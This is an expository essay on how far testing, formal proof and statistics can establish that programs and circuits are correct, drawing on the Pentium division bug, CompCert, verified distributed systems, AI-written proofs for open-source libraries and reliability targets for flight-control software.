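A black-box tester looks only at a circuit's inputs and outputs, not at how it works. The multiplier has so many possible inputs that such a tester can try only a tiny sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concludes that nobody can convincingly show that the multiplier is correct while treating it as a black box. His best-known sentence, that testing may be "used to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", is a corollary of this argument. In context, "never" applies to mechanisms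 with far too many inputs to try them all. In the lecture he adds that testing shows the presence of bugs "very effectively". He wanted people to look inside the mechanism as well as test it.

### What present machines can test

A modern computer with many processor cores can do 10¹⁰ multiplications a second. At that speed the 2⁵⁴ cases would take 1.8 million seconds, or about three weeks. Testing them all would no longer be absurd, though the tester would also need the right answer for each pair, from a method that does not share the circuit's faults.

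But present machines also multiply 64-bit numbers. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of these, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 10²¹ years. A million such computers would still need about 10¹⁵ years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Each bit added to both numbers multiplies the work by four, so a computer four times as fast could test numbers only one bit longer in the same time.

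A function of one 32-bit number can be tested on every possible input. Computers usually store numbers with fractions in floating-point form, the binary equivalent of scientific notation. The single-precision format uses 32 bits, which allows 2³² patterns, about 4.3 billion. Rust, a programming language, has a test that goes through all of them. According to a comment in the test's code, this takes about an hour and would be infeasible for anything larger. At that speed, testing every 64-bit number would take about 490,000 years.

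Such tests find faults. The logarithm of a number usually has infinitely many digits, so the best a program can do is return the nearest number that the format can hold. Programmers call that result correctly rounded. *A Novel Approach to Generate Correctly Rounded Math Libraries* (2020) reports a check of base-2 logarithms for all 32-bit inputs. The function in glibc, a standard library on Linux systems, did not return the correctly rounded result for about fourteen million inputs. Intel's function failed on 276, and the function developed for the paper was right on every input.

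Fourteen million failures are about one in 300 of all inputs, so a few thousand random tests would almost certainly find at least one. The 276 failures are about one in 16 million, so a million random tests would find one only about 6 per cent of the time. The exhaustive test found them all. The follow-up, *RLIBM-32* (2021), describes ten functions that gave the correctly rounded result for every 32-bit input. If the reference answers were right, these tests showed that the functions gave no wrong results.

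For 64-bit numbers, programmers need another approach. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) describes CORE-MATH, a library by Sibidanov, Zimmermann and Glondu. For these larger formats, it either returns the correctly rounded result or prints an error message when it meets a hard case that nobody had previously found. Users may not get an answer for every input, but they should not get a wrong one.

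### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a new circuit for floating-point division. It worked like long division in base four and took each digit of the answer from a table. The circuit looked up each entry using seven bits of the current remainder and four bits of the divisor, so the table had 2¹¹, or 2,048, entries. The possible digits were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The negative digits let the circuit correct for a previous digit that was slightly too large. In decimal, for example, someone who has written 3 as the first digit of 29 can follow it with −1, because 30 − 1 is 29.

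The circuit cannot recover from a larger error. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains why. If the remainder is *p*, the divisor is *d* and the circuit chooses the digit *q*, the next remainder is 4(*p* − *qd*). The current digit and all later ones can contribute at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so the remainder must never exceed (8/3)*d*. Suppose it is just below that limit. If the table gives 2, the next remainder is just below 4(8/3 − 2)*d* = (8/3)*d*, which is still within the limit. If the table gives 0, the next remainder is nearly four times the limit, and later digits cannot make up the difference. On the faulty Pentiums, five entries that should have been 2 were 0.

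Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the fault in 1994 while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, recalls that in June one of his counts of primes disagreed with the published value. He searched his program of some 3,000 lines for mistakes, found that his compiler, which translated the program into machine instructions, was producing faulty code, and thought this was the cause. In October, though, a Pentium and an older 486 gave different sums, and he traced the difference to a single pair of primes, where the Pentium was getting 1/824,633,702,441 wrong.

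Nicely still had to find out which part of the system was responsible, a practical form of Duhem's problem. The error also occurred on a second Pentium with a main circuit board from a different manufacturer. It occurred in another programming language and in a spreadsheet, which ruled out the compiler. It disappeared when he switched off the chip's floating-point unit. A 486 with the same type of data connection as the Pentiums gave the right answer, while a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, made the same error. Unlike the OPERA team, which repeated its measurement with the same loose cable, Nicely changed the suspected parts when he repeated his test.

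Intel had already found the fault in its own tests that summer. It estimated that about one in 9 billion random divisions fails (a rate of 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰). Gwennap reported in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (December 1994) that more than a trillion test divisions at Intel agreed with this estimate. A trillion divisions would produce about 114 failures, enough to measure the rate quite well.

Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong result once every 27,000 years. IBM, which made a competing processor, estimated once every 24 days and stopped selling Pentium computers. Intel had assumed 1,000 divisions a day on random numbers, while IBM assumed 4.2 million a day on numbers it thought would produce an error about once in 100 million divisions. Gwennap objected that most divisions in a spreadsheet repeat earlier ones, and Nicely also thought IBM's figure was much too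 high. Intel nevertheless agreed in December to replace all the chips, and in January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million.

### Random tests and targeted tests

Suppose a tester runs a billion random divisions on a faulty Pentium. Each has a 1 in 9 billion chance of coming out wrong, so the probability that all of them come out right is (1 − 1/9,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000, which is almost exactly *e*^(−1/9), or 0.89. The tester would therefore find the fault only about one time in ten. If the only alternative to a sound divider is one with a fault this rare, a billion passes raise the odds that the divider is sound by 12 per cent.

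A tester needs about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault. On a finished chip, these would take less than four hours, since Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts 9 billion divisions at 75 minutes of division time. But designers want to find faults before the chip exists, when they have to test a simulation, which is much slower. Tests written for other purposes may never hit such a fault. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that the large set of tests run on every version of the mathematical program Mathematica had not produced one natural occurrence of it.

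After Nicely's discovery became public, Andreas Kaiser had a Pentium calculate the reciprocals of about 25 billion random numbers in a day and found 23 failures. Tim Coe, a chip designer, wrote the failing numbers in binary and saw a pattern. In *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Coe describes how he used the pattern to build a model of the divider. The model predicted that 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 would fail unusually early in the calculation. He had no Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and tried the division there. When he multiplied the answer by 3,145,727 again, the result was 256 too small.

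Coe and Peter Tang, who worked with him on a software remedy, later proved that only certain divisors can lead to a bad entry. When the divisor is scaled to lie between 1 and 2 and written in binary, it must begin with one of five patterns, such as 1.0111, and the next six bits must all be 1. Five of the 16 possible beginnings and one in 64 of the possible continuations qualify, so about one random divisor in 205 meets both conditions. A tester who uses only these divisors will therefore see failures about 205 times as often as one who chooses divisors at random.

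Some choices of inputs expose the error even more often. A number just below 3 begins 10.11111 in binary, so it contains the necessary run of 1s. Coe estimated that divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 fail about once in 200,000 divisions. Pratt took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by another. He reported about one substantial error in every 400 divisions.

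| Divisions tested | Failure rate | Tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 in 9 billion | 27 billion |
| Divisors with one of the five patterns and six 1s | 1 in 44 million | 130 million |
| Divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Small whole numbers less a millionth | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |

These comparisons benefit from hindsight, because Coe, Tang and Pratt already knew about the fault. But a tester who knew only that the circuit used a table could have tested the table's boundaries, where the correct digit changes and a designer can easily be off by one entry. Edelman mentions a test program by the computer scientist William Kahan that concentrates on these boundaries. McFearin and Matula (2001), in *Selecting a well distributed hard case test suite*, picked divisions whose results are hardest to round, without using the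 Pentium's table. These tests found the Pentium's errors several orders of magnitude more efficiently than random tests.

Even someone who knows the table can't easily tell which divisions will use a given entry. Each division takes 34 steps, so if every lookup were equally likely to land on any entry, five bad entries out of 2,048 would spoil about 8 per cent of divisions. But Edelman shows that the circuit can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and never before the ninth step.

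It would have been easier to check the table itself, by comparing all 2,048 entries with the condition that the remainder stay within 8/3 times the divisor. This would not have required a single division. Shirriff explains in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) that the Pentium did have a built-in test that read every entry. It combined the entries into a checksum, a number that would almost certainly change if any entry was wrong, and compared that with the expected value. This could catch a table damaged in manufacturing. But the expected value came from the table as Intel had designed it, so the test could not detect an error in the design, even though it read every entry.

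### One test for each class

Dijkstra's remedy was to study the structure of a mechanism until one could say that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". An adder is a simpler example than his multiplier. Suppose a circuit adds two 27-bit numbers column by column, as people do on paper. There are again 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, but in each column the circuit handles only three bits, one from each number and one carried from the column to the right, which have eight possible combinations.

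Suppose an engineer proves from the circuit diagram that the sum digit and carry each column produces depend only on three bits, the two being added and the carry in. The correct digit and carry depend only on the same three bits. For any one column, the 2⁵⁴ possible additions therefore fall into eight classes, and if the column is right for one addition in a class, it is right for all of them. Eight tests for each of the 27 columns would make 216, but fewer are enough because each addition tests every column at once. If every column passes for all eight classes, the circuit adds every pair of numbers correctly.

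Testers call these groups equivalence classes. Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes the same method for programs and notes that it can cover an infinite set of inputs. The proof has to show that success on one member implies success on the others. Showing that the members look similar, or that they all make the program execute the same lines, is not enough.

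The number of division tests can be reduced in a similar way. The Pentium handles signs and exponents separately from the digits, and they have no effect on the fault. Testing every pair of single-precision numbers would require 2⁶⁴ divisions, which would take 58 years at 10¹⁰ a second. If the tester can leave out signs and exponents, 2⁴⁶ pairs remain, which take about two hours. Pratt worked out that 1,738 of these 70 trillion pairs give a wrong single-precision result.

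The more we can establish by reasoning, the fewer tests we need to run. In the lecture, Dijkstra hoped that software could eventually need no tests at all. People who write computer-checked proofs of whole programs have the same goal.

### When the classes are wrong

Testing one input from a class shows how the program handles the rest only if they all behave alike. A common way to round a number to the nearest whole number is to add 0.5 and drop the fraction. A tester might divide the inputs into whole numbers and numbers whose fraction is below, exactly or above a half, then try 3, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7, which all round correctly. *Harder than it looks* (2013), from the makers of the program-analysis tool Frama-C, warns that the method is still wrong. In single precision, for example, it turns 8,388,609 into 8,388,610. Numbers of that size are 1 apart in this format, so the computer can't store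 8,388,609.5 and rounds it up. The class of whole numbers was too broad, because the result also depends on the size of the number.

The Pentium's designers made a similar mistake when they assumed that some combinations of remainder and divisor could never occur. They filled the part of the table they thought unused with zeros, including the five entries that the divider could in fact reach. Pratt points out that testers who believe an entry is unreachable won't try to write a test that reaches it. A plan to test every reachable part of a circuit will therefore miss the parts that people wrongly think are unreachable. Random tests are more likely to reach those parts, because they don't depend on anyone's beliefs about the circuit.

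People still dispute how the designers came to make the mistake. Intel blamed a script that left out some entries when copying the table. Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect because other details of the design prevent the circuit from reaching them. The missing entries follow a consistent line, which suggests a mathematical error. To save time, the circuit looks up a shortened remainder that may be slightly too low. The designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries to allow for this, and they seem to have lowered the top one too by mistake.

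Robert Colwell, who led the design of a later Intel processor, gave a different account. He said that engineers shrank the table shortly before release, relying on a faulty proof, and that the testers trusted the proof and did not test the change thoroughly. Shirriff doubts this, partly because Colwell thought the table came from the 486, which had no such table. Even if the account is wrong, testers who skip cases because of a proof that they are unnecessary can skip the tests that would have exposed an error in the proof. Pratt similarly thinks that proofs checked by hand create false confidence.

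Intel's engineers corrected the five entries and also put 2 in all the unused ones, so the divider no longer depended on a correct judgement about which entries near the boundary it could reach. The new table was also simpler, and its circuit needed about a third fewer terms.

Even a test of every input assumes that a circuit which multiplies two numbers correctly once will do so every time. The assumption held for the Pentium's fault, which always gave the same wrong answer to the same division. But some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly only at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. One of those chips could have passed a test of every pair of numbers in a cool room and then failed in a warm one.

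## Compilers proved correct: what a proof adds to tests and what it leaves open

Formal verification extends Dijkstra's advice to look inside a mechanism instead of only testing it. It means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. A computer usually checks the proof, which can cover every input, even if there are infinitely many. But people can rely on the program only if the specification describes what they want and the machine works as the proof assumes.

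### A program that multiplies any two whole numbers

The following program multiplies two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, by adding, doubling and halving.

1. Set *a* to *x*, *b* to *y* and the total to 0.
2. If *b* is 0, stop. The total is the answer.
3. If *b* is odd, add *a* to the total.
4. Double *a*, halve *b* (dropping any fraction) and go back to step 2.

For 13 × 11, the values at each visit to step 2 are as follows.

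| *a* | *b* | Total | Total + *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 | 0 | 143 |
| 26 | 5 | 13 | 143 |
| 52 | 2 | 39 | 143 |
| 104 | 1 | 39 | 143 |
| 208 | 0 | 143 | 143 |

The last column never changes. A condition that stays true after every step is called an invariant, and here the invariant is that the total plus *a* × *b* equals *x* × *y*. It is true at the start, when the total is 0. If *b* is even, say 2*k*, the next round replaces *a* × 2*k* with 2*a* × *k*, which is the same number. If *b* is odd, say 2*k* + 1, then *a* × *b* is 2*a* × *k* plus *a*, and the program adds that *a* to the total. Since *b* is a whole number that shrinks in every round, it eventually reaches 0. Then *a* × *b* is 0, so the total is *x* × *y*.

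This proves, without running the program, that it is right for every pair of whole numbers. Mathematicians call this kind of argument mathematical induction. Despite the name, it is deductively valid. The program's text fixes what happens in every round, so an argument about an arbitrary round covers them all. The inference from many white swans to all swans is not valid, because nothing comparable fixes the colour of the next swan.

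The proof assumes that numbers can be as large as necessary. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits and drop any part that does not fit. With such numbers, this program gives 0 for 65,536 × 65,536, because the correct answer is 2³², one more than the largest number that 32 bits can hold. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about the size of numbers is false here. An engineer could change the specification to require a correct answer only for products below 2³², and the program would meet it.

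### Proof checkers and false alarms

Proofs about real programs can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and people make mistakes in them, so engineers write them in languages that a computer can check. Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean accept a proof only if a fairly small program, the kernel, confirms every step. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, searches for much of the proof automatically, but programmers often have to supply invariants and other hints.

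The search for a proof can fail even when the program is right. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne describes a function that finds an item in a list and returns the one before it. The function fails if the item comes first, and Dafny detects this. Wayne changes the function to return the last item in that case, and adjusts the specification to match. Dafny then reports an error because the specification refers to the list's last item and Dafny can't rule out that the list is empty. The list can't be empty, because the function has just found something in it, but the prover needs a hint to prove this.

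Wayne concludes that tests can miss faults but don't raise false alarms, and that the reverse is true of provers. Both claims have exceptions, since a test gives a false alarm if its expected answer is wrong, and a prover misses faults that the specification doesn't exclude. Still, a failed test gives the programmer an input to examine, whereas a failed proof may leave it unclear whether the program is wrong or the prover needs help. Wayne therefore thinks that a little testing is worth more than a little verification. He grants that Dafny sometimes produces a concrete counterexample, which is as informative as a failed test.

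### CompCert and Csmith

A faulty compiler, like the one Nicely came across, can make a correct program fail. CompCert, developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, is a compiler for the programming language C with a correctness proof in Rocq. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. The theorem is roughly that if the C standard gives a program a definite meaning, the compiled program behaves as that meaning allows. CompCert translates in many small steps, and the proof shows that each step preserves the program's meaning.

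In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A random program is a useful test only if it has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting a signed integer overflow, and 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between several behaviours. Csmith generates programs whose results do not depend on any of these.

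Each program prints a checksum calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums, so they didn't need to know the correct answer in advance. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and the researchers provisionally took the majority to be right. The method would miss a fault that gave the same wrong answer in every compiler, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers agree on a wrong result.

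In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, for example, compiled a small function incorrectly, so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert had bugs too. Six made it silently produce wrong code, all in the front end, the part that first processes the C text, which the proof did not cover. One of the six made −1 come out greater than 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce instructions containing numbers too large to encode. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught these errors. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

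Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster, although it found some there in every other compiler tested. After about six years of processor time, it had found no case where the development version of CompCert produced wrong code, whereas it took only a few hours to find one in each of the commercial compilers. If CompCert's optimisations had contained faults as common as those in the other compilers, Csmith would almost certainly have found some.

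The result is weaker for features of C that Csmith did not use, such as floating-point numbers, strings and recursion. But the researchers had designed Csmith to find faults in the middle end, so its failure to find any there is good evidence that the proof worked. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's developer extended the verified part to include C's rules for converting between kinds of integer, which had caused some of the faults.

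### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network, for example to keep copies of the same data. The researchers read the code of three such systems with computer-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and tested them.

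They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the verified programs to the network, the disk and the operating system. Some of this code relied on false assumptions, such as that a message would always fit into one network packet. Three bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for instance, did not require the system to carry out each request only once, so a version that repeated requests could have passed the proof. The last two were in verification tools and could make them report success for a program they had not properly checked. They found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

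In both studies, the proofs seem to have removed the faults they were meant to exclude. The remaining faults were in unproved code, specifications, tools and assumptions about the environment. A proof leaves doubt about these parts, but it usually reduces the overall doubt because people have less to check. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), for example, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues report security proofs for the messaging program Signal that run to about 6.5 million lines. Lean checked those lines, so reviewers can concentrate on the roughly 26,000 lines that specify the properties and describe the processor. Errors at the boundaries of a proof are also often easy to test for. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

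### Errors in specifications

Specifications are harder to check, because there may be nothing more exact to compare them with. Wayne discovered after writing his example that his specification was wrong. For the list *a*, *r*, *x*, *r*, a function looking for *x* should return the first *r*. Under his specification, any answer equal to the last item meant that *x* came first, so this correct result violated it. Dafny failed to verify the function, which in this case was a useful warning. If his specification had instead been too weak, Dafny could have verified a faulty function.

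Sometimes nobody thinks of the condition that matters. In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) imagines a class discussing the year 2000 problem. A bank's program stores only the last two digits of each year, so at the end of 1999 it calculates interest for −99 years instead of one. At 2 per cent, a balance of $10,000 becomes about $1,400. One student blames the specification for not covering how the program represents dates. Another can't see which theorem would have helped, since the compound interest formula is correct, even for −99 years.

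Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, add that a checked proof applies only to the model of the program it uses. If someone describes a program in Lean and proves a theorem about that description, the theorem may not hold for the program that people run. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their point follows from the definition of a proof.

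### Can anyone prove a program correct?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program proofs would never earn the confidence people have in mathematics. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the theorem in other work, which tends to expose errors. They thought program proofs were too long and dull for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line input/output program and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". They also argued that a real program's specification would be nearly as complicated as the program, and that programs change too often for proofs to keep up.

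One reply is that a computer can check a long, dull proof better than people can. The social process isn't always reliable either. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. CompCert also shows that a proof can prevent faults that affect every comparable program, even if nobody reads the proof out of interest. A post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), quotes that result.

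The 1979 argument still applies to the parts a computer can't check. Keles points out that people trusted CompCert and the seL4 operating-system kernel partly because other researchers had reviewed them and built on them. Computer-written proofs now appear much faster than people can review their specifications.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He rejected the appeal to social processes, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever people think of it. But he argued that a proof can establish only how a program runs on an abstract machine, which does exactly what its rules require. A real computer is a physical object, and how it will behave is an empirical question that no proof can settle.

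In 1989, ten computer scientists replied in a letter that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of the field. Fetzer's conclusion is right, but it applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, which assume that the steel is as strong as labelled. The proof shows that the program meets its specification if the machine follows its description. If the program breaks its specification, some assumption must be false, as in Duhem's account of experiments. It could be the assumption that the processor works as described, which was false of the faulty Pentium. But a processor has usually had far more testing than a new program, because millions of people may use it for other work.

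Fetzer also asked, "How do we verify the verifiers?" If another program checks the proof checker, someone must check that program too, and so on. Yampolskiy infers that a proof can only make correctness more probable. This is true in the sense that a proof can't give complete certainty, but the remaining doubt may be very small. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that a proof checker is a small program that people can verify, and thinks it is virtually impossible for it to accept an invalid proof.

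The code outside a proof assistant's kernel is larger than the kernel and can mislead users. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean putting check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The fault was in how Lean cuts pieces out of text, and its kernel's logic was sound. Lean's developers have fixed the fault. According to Keles, a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

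Regehr, who worked on Csmith, similarly says that to be confident in CompCert, people need to check that its descriptions of C and the processor are right, or compare its output with that of other compilers. Donald Knuth once warned readers to beware of bugs in a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it."

### The cost, and the proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. The seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years of work, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) counts 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof per line of C, and about 435 verified lines of C per person-year.

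Large language models, AI systems that write text and code, have changed this. They are well suited to writing proofs, since a mistaken step does no harm if the checker rejects it and the model tries again. AI also gives people more reason to want proofs because, as Gavran (2026) notes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, programmers often don't fully understand the code that AI writes for them.

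Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, for example to read images. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, tests all 123 by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Claude proved that the properties checked by these tests hold for every input within a size limit, including inputs the tests never tried.

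EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 entry points, which are small test programs that pass an input to a library. The claim is that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could try them all. The claim holds in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory, for programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their code in a single file.

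The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and corrected hundreds of faults that the earlier tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer. Wayne's doubts about partial verification apply less to this project because attempts to prove a program safe exposed real faults.

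The proofs are about compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler being right. As Keles explains, they depend on the descriptions of the processor and of Linux. They don't cover the same library compiled for another kind of processor, programs that run several tasks at once, or faulty hardware. They also don't show that a library gives the right answer. A library that decompressed a file into the wrong text could satisfy the property, as long as it didn't crash or fail one of its own checks.

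In other parts of the project, Claude went beyond proving the absence of crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. That proof could not show that the description was accurate, so the project ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

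## Flight-control software: how much confidence a run without failures gives

Engineers can try to measure how often a program fails even when they can't test every input or prove the whole program correct. In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is a probability below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that only just met this target would have about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophic failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't consider the target unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems, but it is difficult to find out whether a program meets it.

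### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long run of passes would be surprising, so statisticians look for the failure rate at which the run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

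*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a program passes all *n* tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.3 per cent after 1,000 tests. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the rule to a program that turns ordinary language into formal engineering models. The program succeeded in all 604 trials, so the rule gives an upper bound of 0.497 per cent, and the exact bound is 0.495 per cent.

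The 95 per cent means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would have had no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing all the tests, as Salako and Zhao explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, which can't be calculated without a prior.

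For a system that runs continuously and fails at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of *t* hours without failure is *e*^(−*rt*), and the 95 per cent upper bound on *r* after such a run is about 3/*t*. To show with that confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

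Even a successful airliner's flight record falls short of this. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, report that the Airbus A320 and its sister models had made some 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours, apparently without a critical failure of the flight-control system. That is about 150 million hours. Even if the software had never changed, the rule of three would give a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 20 times the target.

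Testing is feasible for more modest targets. Salako and Zhao give a target of one failure in 1,000 demands for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so about 4,600 test demands without a failure would be enough.

### Butler and Finelli's test durations

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considered in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) whether any statistical method could avoid such long tests. They first explain why software can have a failure rate, even though it doesn't wear out and a program either meets its specification or does not. A faulty program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the fault. The aircraft supplies inputs in an unpredictable sequence, so the failures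 are random when seen from outside.

The paper's example is a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Such a system would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers can shorten the wait for a failure by running several copies at once.

| Copies on test | Expected time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
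| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Critical flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so measuring the rate properly would take longer than waiting for one failure.

Another approach is to extrapolate from bugs already fixed. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and start again. They then fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the falling failure rate and use it to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, it falls by a factor of about four with each repair.

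At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so the program must fail on no more than about one input in 3.6 × 10¹⁴. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level once the programmers removed 23 bugs. But they cannot remove the 23rd bug until it has caused a failure, which would take about 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years. For the six programs, the predicted wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These predictions depend on a trend observed over six repairs continuing while the failure rate falls by another eleven orders of magnitude.

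Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a military-style command and control system. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

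Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system needs fewer tests if it receives fewer inputs during a mission. If testers can also run each test much faster than the inputs arrive in service, the total testing time can be short. The following figures are for the same target and assume each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
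| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

The exception doesn't help with flight-control software, which handles at least ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also think the lower rows are optimistic, because slower systems usually do more computing for each input, and testers need time to decide whether each answer is right.

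### Three versions of one program

Designers protect aircraft against hardware failures by installing several computers that vote. They can do something similar with software by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, each of the three possible pairs fails together with probability 10⁻¹², so the system fails on about three inputs in 10¹². It is feasible to test each version to one failure in a million, and designers who assume independence can then calculate the system's failure rate instead of testing for it.

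The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 per cent level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another team's version is more likely to fail on it too.

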